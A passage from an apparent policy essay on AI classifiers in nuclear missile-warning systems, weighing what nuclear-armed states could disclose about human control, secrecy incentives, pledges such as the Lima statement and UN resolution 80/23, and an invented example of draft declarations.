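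The theory fits less well when a rival fears error instead of deception. Monitoring works in the model by deterring a choice, but nobody chooses for a classifier to misread an unfamiliar missile. The system's owner may be keeping every promise and not know the fault exists. To judge the danger, the rival would need to know when the system fails, and for missed attacks, that information would help it attack. The INF sensor could reveal the fact that mattered without exposing the secrets around it. No device could do the same here, because a rival that learned which missiles a warning system misses would know which ones to build. False alarms are easier to disclose, because a count alone reveals little.

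Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state will already have disclosed anything it benefits from disclosing, so only damaging information is left to bargain over. Washington's curt reply to Brezhnev in 1979 suggests that this assumption is too optimistic, since Washington had already given its NATO allies a fuller account. If governments withhold harmless facts out of pride or habit, they could offer some reassurance without negotiating.

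The theory can identify a level of disclosure that both sides could accept, but that doesn't help if one side doesn't want to reassure the other. Daley stresses that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that today's great powers have that interest, since they have had no recent scare comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis and may withhold agreement to gain leverage in other disputes. Weisiger also finds it far from obvious that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more willing to negotiate.

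### Revealing a capability without a deal

Governments sometimes reveal military secrets without any agreement. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long studied this choice in long peacetime rivalries, using the American effort to hunt Soviet missile submarines as their main case. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain political influence, but its adversary can then work on a countermeasure. Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

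By these tests, a gap in satellite coverage should stay secret. The classifier's errors are a mixed case, since retraining can correct them but takes time. An officer's authority to reject any score is the best candidate for disclosure, because a missile designer could do little about it.

Green and Long write about states that want to look strong, but looking strong can conflict with calming a rival. A display of excellent missile warning might deter an attack, but it might also suggest that the state is readier to launch on warning.

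In *Article Review 145*, a generally favourable review of their article, Holmes (2020) adds that a state can show what a system is able to do while keeping the technical details secret. The US Space Force has done something similar by publishing headline results for its false-track filter. This is a good way to impress people but is less useful for reassurance, because a rival worried about a mistaken launch mostly wants to know how the system behaves when something goes wrong.

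### Why governments wait

If an agreement is easier while a classifier still stands alone, governments should negotiate before engineers connect it to other systems. They rarely do this with new military technology. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) attributes the delay to secrecy. A state that leads in a technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but its competitors hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how far ahead it is. It sees no reason to accept limits on an advantage it expects to keep. By the time it discovers that others have nearly caught up, the technology is already emerging or in service, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win.

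Early limits appeal only to a leader that is unusually far-sighted and has reason to think its advantage will be brief. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, original data on agreements since 1850 that restricted technologies in advance, and two little-known cases (weather weapons and deep-sea missile launch systems). Canfil calls the problem the "opacity trap" in a 2026 journal article on why states wait to govern emerging technologies.

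Missile warning seems prone to such a trap. Nearly all the public evidence about AI in early warning is American, so the United States may believe it has a long lead over Russia and China, and it can't easily check. But the advantage of having a better classifier is less obvious than that of having a new weapon. If a Chinese system became better at rejecting sun glints, the United States would be safer too, so an American government that feared losing its lead would have less reason to refuse an agreement on disclosure.

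Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that governments want to stay flexible early in adopting a technology, but thinks people exaggerate the problem of rapid change. Armed forces absorb AI slowly enough, in its view, that an agreement reached now would cover systems that remain unsettled for years. The false-track filter supports this view, with about three years between the winning proposal and the planned delivery. A rule about what software may do in a warning centre could outlast many versions of the code, whereas a rival that had inspected the code itself might have to inspect it again after the next update.

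## Why nuclear-armed states value secrecy differently

Explaining even a simple rule about warning software would be riskier for some governments than for others. Disclosing that all warning data passes through one centre might do little harm to a state with hundreds of well-hidden missiles, but could be dangerous for a state with twenty. The risk depends on the size and vulnerability of a state's forces, how many warning sensors it has, and whether its strategy relies on keeping rivals unsure.

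### Why the same disclosure costs some states more

The size of a state's arsenal matters because an attacker has to destroy every missile to escape retaliation. Suppose a state has 20 mobile missiles, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker would destroy all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. If a disclosure raised the chance for each missile to 97 per cent, that figure would rise to 54 per cent. If a state with 400 missiles made the same disclosure, the number it could expect to have left would fall from 40 to 12, but its chance of losing all of them would still be only about one in 200,000.

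The arithmetic for sensors is similar. Two independent sensors that each detect 90 per cent of attacks will both miss an attack 1 per cent of the time. If a disclosure lets the attacker blind one of them, the figure rises to 10 per cent. With five such sensors, losing one raises it from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The chance of a miss grows tenfold in both cases, but only the two-sensor system becomes unreliable. Real networks are less safe than these figures suggest, because sensors can share a weakness, especially if one classifier scores the data from all of them.

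A state's plans for retaliation also affect how much it values secrecy. A state that plans to absorb an attack and respond later relies on its weapons surviving, so it may still be able to retaliate even if its warning system has a blind spot. A state that plans to launch before the warheads land could lose its missiles because of the same blind spot. Some states also want rivals to be unsure how many weapons they have or when they would use them. Disclosing even a mundane fact harms these states, because it removes some of the doubt that discourages an attack.

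### What the five recognised nuclear powers have said

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, collected what their officials and experts had written about the uses of AI, including in early warning:

| | Officials | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Want better tactical warning and attack assessment | AI could make warnings faster and more precise |
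| Britain | None listed | AI could help with data analysis, prediction and threat detection |
| France | AI could help process information and improve early warning | AI could help detect threats early |
| China | Want better strategic early warning | AI could help collect and analyse data and identify threats |
| Russia | None listed | AI could help detect threats quickly and predict damage |

Only the French officials in this list explicitly connect AI to early warning, and they were not discussing nuclear weapons. The experts in all five countries see much the same uses for AI, so official silence is poor evidence that a state isn't interested.

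American officials have become more explicit since then, as General Cotton's 2025 statement showed. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and nuclear policy at the White House and the State Department, goes further in ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI*, arguing that AI has to be used throughout NC3 and will be hugely beneficial for early warning, as long as the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, says in the same podcast that how each country's military integrates AI is "obviously a well-kept secret". Neither explains why it should be secret, which suggests that the question is little debated in Washington. The United States can safely be more open than most nuclear-armed states because its forces are large and many of its warheads are on submarines.

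Russia has a comparably large arsenal and reveals far less, so the size of a state's arsenal cannot fully explain how much it discloses. Russia's most direct statement came in a December 2024 interview with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, in the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. Su and colleagues quote him as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical". He explained that the AI his forces were introducing, even to automate some routine operations, had not been fully studied, and that weapons of such "colossal power" need constant human attention.

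Karakaev confirmed that the Rocket Forces are introducing AI, but did not say where. The word "currently" also leaves room for a different policy once the technology improves. His remarks reveal nothing about early warning, which is the job of a different service, the Aerospace Forces. Russian experts are a little more forthcoming. Saltini finds that they consider AI especially useful for processing radar data, where they think a malfunction would do comparatively little harm, although some worry about its effect in a crisis even there.

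Moscow says it avoids talks about rules for military AI because states do not yet share an understanding of the subject, but it has not explained its silence on AI in early warning. A plausible reason is that its warning network is more fragile than its missile force. The network lost radars that were left on foreign soil after 1991, and it has since come under Ukrainian drone attack. Russian doctrine also treats an attack on NC3 as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, so Moscow evidently places great importance on protecting these systems.

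Britain has a formal, long-standing policy of not discussing detailed nuclear command and control matters. Defence minister Coaker (2025) cited it in *Nuclear Weapons* (HL4966), an answer to the House of Lords about AI in NC3. Coaker promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor denies that AI is used in them.

Later questions produced no more information. In May 2025 a member of Parliament asked directly whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or policy. Another minister, Pollard (2025), began the reply, *Nuclear Weapons*, with two general sentences about responsible AI and research into its risks. Pollard began with the same two sentences in March 2026, when asked about safeguards for AI in the submarine force.

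The British government cites the policy as its reason for not answering, without explaining what harm an answer would do. Two explanations seem likely. The first is that Britain guarantees only one missile submarine on patrol at any time, so a leak that helped an enemy find it could expose the whole deterrent. That justifies secrecy about communications with the submarine better than secrecy about missile warning, because the submarine is meant to survive an attack whether or not anyone detects the attack coming. The second is that the warning radar at Fylingdales works as part of the American network, and Britain could not say much about its software without disclosing an ally's secrets. Parliament has wanted Britain to take a more public role. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* reported that in December 2023 a House of Lords committee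 urged the government to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command.

France is similarly quiet. According to Saltini, French officials consider current AI too immature to address seriously in doctrine, and the country's debate about deterrence is traditionally so conservative that raising the subject can look like a departure from settled policy. The silence is partly habit, so France could probably say more with little risk to its security. For example, it counts the ability to keep operating without AI in extreme situations among the measures that make its armed forces resilient. If that applies to nuclear warning, saying so would reassure a rival without revealing a blind spot.

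### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

The nuclear-armed states outside the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have said even less officially. Su and colleagues find no clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons from India, Israel or North Korea. India has published an outline of its nuclear command structure, and retired Indian officers have called for human oversight and transparency, but government documents largely avoid the subject. Pakistan has endorsed an international text on human control, but otherwise discusses military AI without mentioning nuclear weapons.

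India and Pakistan also have very little time to assess an incoming missile. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, and hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile was nuclear. With so little time, a published figure for how long the software takes to classify a missile would be valuable to an attacker. India could also use it to judge how likely Pakistan was to make a mistake.

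Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly describe the software that would inform a decision to use them. North Korea has a small force and strongly wants to look ready to use it. Its 2022 nuclear law allows pre-emptive use and provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Pyongyang therefore advertises a form of automation but keeps how it works secret, which is the opposite of what a rival worried about false alarms would want.

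### Open about intentions, closed about capabilities

China has the most developed argument for secrecy. The Tsinghua University professor Wu Riqiang explains its military basis in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). Wu argues that China's deterrent relies on "first-strike uncertainty", which means an enemy must doubt that it could destroy every Chinese weapon in a surprise attack, and the doubt must be large enough to deter it. In the earlier example, the state with 20 missiles had an 88 per cent chance that at least one would survive. An attacker that doesn't know whether there are 20 missiles or 60 cannot calculate that chance.

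Beijing Review (2012) used the "empty fortress" story from a classic Chinese novel as an example of how opacity can protect militarily weak countries. In the story, the statesman Zhuge Liang has too few soldiers to defend a city, so he makes it look open and undefended, and the enemy general suspects a trap and withdraws. The trick works only if the enemy cannot look inside, so a state that has used it successfully has a strong reason to refuse inspections.

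China is nonetheless open about some things. According to Wu's chapter in a 2016 Carnegie Endowment volume by Chinese specialists, the government gives most attention to its intentions, followed by the history of its nuclear programme and then its existing forces, and reveals almost nothing about future plans. Its central statement of intent is no first use, the promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Most Chinese scholars consider this more informative than a count of warheads. They point out that the United States doesn't worry about Britain's considerable nuclear capabilities, because it has no quarrel with Britain.

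Western critics reply that a government can change its intentions overnight or lie about them, while building missiles takes years. This objection is serious but weaker for software, which can change almost as fast as a policy.

Wu also reports a common view among Chinese scholars that transparency favours the strong. A powerful state can look impressive by publishing its numbers, then press a weaker state to do the same, which would expose the weaker state's vulnerabilities. The United States could disclose exactly how many warheads it has without weakening its deterrent, but China could not safely reveal the number and location of its own. Some scholars go further and call the demand for openness a trap, because Beijing looks guilty when it refuses, and Washington benefits. The scholar Guo Rui found that Western media gave China more credit for transparency when their countries had friendlier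 relations with it. If so, disclosing more would do little for Beijing's reputation.

China's official position follows the same reasoning. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that transparency must be voluntary and suited to each country's security, and that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". It calls no first use the most practical form of transparency. The ministry confirms that China is improving its strategic early warning and its command and control. It discusses AI separately, in a passage on talks with the United States that affirms human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It does not disclose whether Chinese warning software uses AI.

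China has sometimes been much more open. In the 1980s and 1990s, according to Wu, American visitors saw almost all of China's nuclear weapons research facilities and its test sites. China knew that some were intelligence officers but let them in because relations were good. In 1999 the Cox Report, the product of a congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied. The exchanges stopped, and American attempts to revive them failed.

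Wu takes this as evidence that China wants trust before transparency, whereas Western governments hope that transparency will produce trust. He traces the difference to a Chinese philosophical tradition of settling the large question first. A simpler explanation is that China and the United States were nearly allies against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, so American knowledge of Chinese weapons was less threatening. Either way, a government that insists on trust first will offer the least information during a hostile period, when a rival most needs it.

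Some Chinese secrecy is less carefully reasoned. Wu notes that the address of the missile force's headquarters did not appear on any map, although senior American officials had visited it several times. He blames inertia for such rules. Yang Chengjun, a Chinese nuclear strategist, has argued that excessive secrecy shows a lack of confidence. Secrets also get out by accident. In 2014, a provincial environmental office apparently confirmed the existence of a new long-range missile on its website.

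### Whether a larger Chinese arsenal changes the argument

Uncertainty about the size of an arsenal matters most when the arsenal is small. An older paper by Wu put China's arsenal at about 290 warheads, against 3,800 for the United States and 4,350 for Russia. By 2025, outside estimates had risen to around 600. Li Bin, another Chinese specialist cited in the Carnegie Endowment chapter, expected China to rely less on hiding how many weapons it has and more on hiding where they are. He also thought commercial satellite images would make some older forms of concealment pointless.

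There are signs that China is becoming less secretive about its nuclear forces. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together for the first time. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) describes a recent article in which Wu suggests that China may be entering an era when it is confident enough in its arsenal to take part in measures to reduce nuclear risks. Rust, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that a sudden end to Chinese secrecy would not necessarily be good news, because it could mean a move away from a defensive posture. This is speculative, but displaying missiles at a parade is more likely to frighten an enemy than to reassure one.

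However, a larger arsenal makes China more secure only if the threat to it grows more slowly. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found growing concern among Chinese authors between 2017 and 2022 that new military technology was making the balance their small deterrent depends on more fragile. Missile defence is part of the problem. Suppose the state with 20 missiles builds 80 more, and each missile still has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If the enemy's defences can stop ten missiles, the chance that any gets through is about 42 per cent, down from 88 per cent with 20 missiles and no enemy defences. Chinese experts also fear that AI will help the United States find mobile launchers, which would undermine the secrecy about location that Li Bin expected to replace secrecy about numbers.

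The growth of China's warning network could instead change when its leaders must decide whether to retaliate. Su and colleagues describe layers of satellites, long-range radars and radars designed to detect stealth aircraft, though they find no direct link between these and AI. American officials believe China may be moving towards launch on warning, and cite its new missile silos as evidence. Yang, a retired missile force officer, claimed in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) notes that launch on warning would be a major change even if the missiles were made ready only in a crisis. Chinese leaders could previously wait until they had confirmed a nuclear attack, but under the new posture they would have very little time to decide whether to launch.

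A mobile missile survives because the enemy cannot find it, but a missile in a silo may depend on China detecting the attack and launching in time. As China's arsenal grows and relies more on silos and launch on warning, China has less reason than before to hide how many missiles it has and more reason to hide the weaknesses of its warning system. Other countries also have more reason to ask about the warning software, because a false alarm in China could now lead to a launch.

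### Whether rivals would exploit openness

American sceptics conclude from the same record that the United States should stop expecting anything in return. Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon policy official, makes this case forcefully in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that Washington wants to stabilise, so they have no use for the stability that arms control is supposed to provide and instead accept agreements to gain an advantage. He says that the Soviet Union exploited American compliance while cheating, and that its largest build-up of missiles able to strike American forces followed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He supports keeping lines of communication open, but doubts that greater transparency would change what Moscow or Beijing wants.

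NATO governments jointly concluded in 2018 that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. Moscow published nothing comparable to the US Senate's 1980 report on false alarms, and disclosure about AI in missile warning has been just as one-sided. If one state's disclosures were enough to make others disclose more, there should be more evidence of it by now.

Trachtenberg's argument is weaker when applied to warning systems. The Soviet build-up after 1972 shows that a rival may not return restraint, but the treaty limited weapons, and the Soviet decisions did not depend on Washington having revealed too much. Trachtenberg also reasons from the rivals' political goals, but a government that wants to displace the United States still has no interest in being destroyed because of a computer error. If an American disclosure makes that government less likely to launch in a panic, Americans benefit even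 if it discloses nothing in return.

Whether a rival matches a disclosure is therefore a separate issue from whether the rival can exploit it. Russia's failure to publish its own false alarms was disappointing, but it did not make the American figures dangerous. A table of missed launches by missile type would be dangerous even if Russia published one too, because each side could exploit the other's. Sceptics are right to demand that a disclosure be safe for a hostile government to see, but they have less reason to insist that the other side match it.

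### What an unequal exchange would have to offer

If the United States and China exchanged identical lists of what their AI does in early warning, China would probably feel it had the worse deal. Suppose each side gains 4 units of security from what it learns, but the United States loses 1 unit by disclosing and China loses 5. The United States ends up 3 units better off and China 1 unit worse off, so Beijing refuses. An unequal exchange can succeed if Washington adds something that reduces its own security by 1 unit and is worth 2 to Beijing, which leaves the United States 2 units better off and China 1.

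Chinese officials have long asked the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals to disclose first. In 1993 a Chinese legislator, Peng Qingyuan, proposed that they do so and that nobody demand the same measures from every country. The United States could meet that request at little risk to its security by explaining what happens to a track its software rejects, or which decisions its warning crews must make without AI.

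These facts, however, do not address China's main fear, that the United States could find and destroy its missiles. To ease that fear, Washington would have to accept limits on its ability to do so, and Vaddi doubts it would. In ChinaTalk's discussion of submarines, Vaddi points out that the United States prefers its rivals to have secure forces in peacetime but would want to be able to find those forces in a nuclear war. Beijing would also welcome an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Washington has always declined to make.

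A promise not to attack or break into each other's warning and command systems might be easier to accept. Saltini reports that China has already said nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets. Such a promise would be hard to verify, and American planners would have to give up some options. But it would make it less risky for China to reveal anything about its warning network, since the information would be less useful to a country that kept its word.

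In return, Washington would do best to ask for something close to what China already considers acceptable. Beijing will not publish radar coverage or error rates, but it says openness about policy and intentions matters most. A rule that two officers must use independent sensors to confirm any warning before it reaches the leadership is arguably a policy, and China could state it without revealing where its sensors are.

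## Public declarations of how AI is used in warning

If China published such a two-officer rule, that would be a declaratory disclosure, a public statement of policy or practice with no means of checking it. This is the easiest kind of disclosure to make, because a government doesn't have to admit an inspector or negotiate with a rival. Nearly everything that nuclear-armed states have disclosed about AI and nuclear weapons takes this form.

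### What the pledges on human control cover

The Pentagon made the broadest pledge in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024).

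The difference matters for software that works early in the chain. Suppose a warning system sent its software's conclusions straight to a national leader, who launched on a false alarm. The country would have kept a promise worded like the Lima statement, because a human made the decision, but it would probably have broken one worded like the posture review, because nobody checked the information that led to the decision.

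The Pentagon could argue, however, that scoring one track among thousands is not "critical" to informing the president. Software could then discard most potential missile events without anyone seeing them, and the Pentagon would still be keeping its promise. A stricter reading, under which a crew looks at each event, would be workable in principle, since the US Space Force's roughly 6,500 potential missile events a month come to about nine an hour.

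The Lima statement is narrower than the posture review, but China joined it, whereas the review commits only the United States. France, Britain and the United States had also used the "informing and executing" wording in a 2022 paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states, where they called it long-standing policy. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI.

### Why the 2023 declaration has no nuclear sentence

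The United States then tried to persuade other countries to adopt this wording. Its 2023 draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines, included a sentence asking governments to keep humans in control of the same "informing and executing" actions. According to Shanahan, the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

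Su and colleagues report that officials of countries without nuclear weapons objected to the sentence in closed meetings, saying that a principle of human control might legitimise human decisions to use the weapons. A government that considers any nuclear strike unacceptable has reason not to endorse a rule about who should order one. The United States wanted as many endorsements as it could get, so it dropped the sentence.

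The omission is therefore poor evidence that any nuclear power wants to automate. It does show that a sentence meant to reassure a nuclear rival can offend other governments whose signatures the drafters also need. Su and colleagues suggest returning to the sentence, which would be easier to agree on in a text for nuclear-armed states alone.

### What still stands, and what American law adds

| Text | What it covers | Would it stop software from discarding a warning track unseen? | Standing in late 2026 |
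|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Perhaps, depending on what counts as "critical" | Policy of the previous administration; current force unclear |
| US–British–French paper, 2022 | The same actions, for all three countries | Perhaps | Still cited as French and British policy in December 2025 |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Not binding; China restated the principle in 2026 |
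| US defence act for 2025, section 1638(b) | Nuclear safeguards, including human action in executing the president's decisions | Probably not | In force as a statement of policy |
| Senate committee draft of the defence act for 2027 | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | No | Before Congress in late October |

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that it was not yet clear whether later administrations would follow through. The Trump administration does not seem to have repudiated the statement. The posture review is easier to undo, since a new administration can replace its predecessor's nuclear policy without consulting anyone abroad.

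The statute is the firmest of these commitments because only Congress can repeal it. The full text, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, states that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards and names three things to protect: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that humans must act to carry out the president's decisions. The word "informing" no longer appears. A lawyer could argue that a filter that deletes real tracks damages a safeguard, but none of the three examples is about warning. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning.

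Congress may soon go further on launch decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft on 10 June that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence act, but the Senate's was still at the committee stage. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still calling for stronger limits on military AI in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The launch ban, if it becomes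 law, will apply to the end of the warning chain, where American policy was already least in doubt.

### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, contains the most specific public request for declarations. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control and ruling out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It then asks those states to tell "relevant forums" how they are carrying out the policies, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

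This is broader than the Lima statement because it covers the whole system and asks governments to explain how human control works in practice. To comply fully, a government would have to describe the officer's role, at least in outline. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", and the security exemption lets each state decide how much to explain.

The resolution also avoids the problem that caused the 2023 sentence to fail. It repeats the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times in two pages, so a state could support human control without accepting that anyone should keep the weapons.

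The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the reasons that several of them gave:

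- Russia considered it premature to discuss the subject in the General Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. China's reasoning was similar.
- Pakistan thought the text ignored risks outside command systems. It also complained that the drafters had overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

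The Western objection is accurate, since the resolution mentions only benefits for disarmament and its verification. But it is a weak reason not to publish a policy, and these three governments had already published most of one. Pakistan's second complaint is more relevant to disclosure, since the risk does differ from state to state. None of the reasons in this summary was that a statement of human control would help an enemy.

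The United States made a more sweeping objection in the same round of voting, but to a separate resolution on military AI in general. The American delegation warned of "centralized control over a critical technology" when explaining its vote against that resolution (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It had supported an earlier version the year before.

In resolution 80/23, the Assembly attributes the "informing and executing" formula to France and Britain and mentions the United States only in connection with the Lima statement, although the United States also signed the 2022 paper. This would interest a suspicious rival, but the drafters may simply have wanted to name each country once. The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026, but it is unclear whether that session has produced a successor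 resolution.

### What advocates want states to declare

Two years before the Lima meeting, Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers issue a joint, legally non-binding declaration committing them to human involvement in early warning as well as in launch decisions. Kahn argued that they would give up no existing capability, because no country yet used machine learning in early warning. This argument no longer holds for the United States, whose new missile-warning software uses machine learning, according to its developer. To join such a declaration, the United States would now have to describe, and perhaps restrict, software already in service.

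Su and colleagues want each nuclear-armed state to issue its own declaration that outlines its strategy for integrating AI and commits it to using AI safely and responsibly. The UN Security Council could then endorse these commitments. Separate declarations suit states with very different command systems, and China would probably prefer them to a common template. Endorsement looks harder to get, because any of the five permanent members could veto it, and four of them voted against the General Assembly's much milder request two months after the proposal appeared.

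Higgins (2025) recommends in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that governments publicly define their AI terms and state their doctrines for AI and nuclear weapons. Higgins, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, thinks this could help prevent a race to automate too much. He also lists precautions for the warning system, such as checking AI conclusions against independent sources and ensuring the system still works without AI. He intends them as engineering advice, but governments could also usefully include them in a declaration. Disclosing that a warning centre can operate with its AI switched off could somewhat reassure a rival while giving a missile designer little useful information.

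In a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball gave a further reason for looking beyond the launch decision. He warned that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them. He also quoted a March 2026 statement by the head of US Strategic Command that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. That sentence appeared in a passage about building an "AI-first" workforce, but it reveals more about how the command uses AI than the Lima statement does.

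### Three sentences about the invented classifier

The government of the invented country could write a declaration about its classifier at several levels of precision. All three of these sentences would be true:

| Draft sentence | What would reassure a rival | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "A human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons." | The government has publicly rejected a fully automatic launch | Nothing |
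| 2. "Our warning software uses machine learning to score tracks, but no score can alert our nuclear forces, and an officer must endorse every warning before it reaches the commander." | A software error has to get past a person before anyone prepares to launch | The classifier exists, and warnings depend on an officer's judgement |
| 3. "Tracks that score below 20 out of 100 go to a second list, which our officers opened on 12 days last year." | Very little | A missile that scores 19 will probably escape the officer's notice unless radar detects it |

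The second sentence is the best because it directly addresses the fear of a mistaken launch and reveals little that a competent intelligence service would not already have guessed. It is also more specific, making three claims that could turn out to be false, whereas the first sentence was true even of Perimeter.

The third sentence is the most precise and the worst. A rival worried about a false alarm wants to know what happens when the classifier gives a false track a high score, but this sentence is about low scores. A figure about high scores would be more useful, such as "Last year the classifier scored 40 false tracks above 90, and our officers rejected all of them." That is some evidence that the human check works, and it doesn't identify a missile the system would miss. The government would have to leave out what caused the 40 errors.

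Still, drafting the third sentence could do some good even if nobody published it. A minister who asked how often officers open the second list would learn that they do so once a month. The sensible response would be to have them check it on every shift and then publish the new rule without the cut-off score.

### Whether unchecked words are worth anything

The main objection to declarations is that a state with something to hide would make the same ones. In the earlier calculation, a statement of human control lowered a rival's estimate of the probability of hidden automation only from 30 to 26 per cent. Saltini and Pan write that even if every nuclear state promised human control, there would be no simple way to verify it. A declaration is more believable if a lie would probably be discovered and its discovery would be damaging to the state.

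Domestic law can make a false declaration more likely to be discovered, because a government that secretly broke a statutory ban would need its own officials, engineers and contractors to stay silent. Suppose 200 people know that a declaration is false, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 87 per cent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 per cent, and changing a setting in warning software might take fewer people than that. Secrecy laws lower the chance further. Disclosure is more likely in countries with a free press and an opposition, so the same declaration is better evidence when it comes from the United States than when it comes from Russia or China.

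Legislators can increase the number of people who examine how AI is used in warning. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate draft would create a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would require realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. Those provisions could matter more for warning than the ban on AI launch decisions. They might cover a missile-warning classifier, because the review in what appears to be the underlying bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers AI capabilities that the Pentagon uses, with some exemptions, as well as autonomous weapons. Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), is clearer on this point because it classifies any use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence".

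A rival would not see the repository or the test results, but it would know that people outside the warning command had seen them, including political opponents of the government. The rival should also check whether these people have the means to do the work, since the Pentagon office that would run the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

A false declaration about early-warning software could go undetected much longer than one about a radar. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, but the radar's enormous size and the direction it faced exposed the lie. The Reagan administration refused to conclude a new strategic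 arms treaty while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the 1972 treaty.

Lying also hurts a government only if people can agree that it lied, so declarations need shared definitions. Su and colleagues find no shared meaning for "human in the loop", "human on the loop" (usually a person who supervises and can step in) or "human control". In China, even "NC3" refers mainly to the software used in technical command-and-control systems, while the American definition also includes situational awareness, planning and decision-making. The two governments could sign a pledge on human control of NC3, do quite different things and both claim to have kept it.

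Talks on autonomous conventional weapons offer some material for a better definition of human control. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report which found that states want operators to have enough information about a system's capabilities and to be able to interrupt it or switch it off. For a warning classifier, human control could mean that officers can see every track the software rejects, overrule any score and carry on working if the classifier is off, all conditions that a system either meets or does not. Russia called discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate in the conventional talks, so a definition that every nuclear power accepts is unlikely soon. A government could still publish its own, as Higgins recommends, and give others a standard to judge it by.

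### When a true pledge gives false comfort

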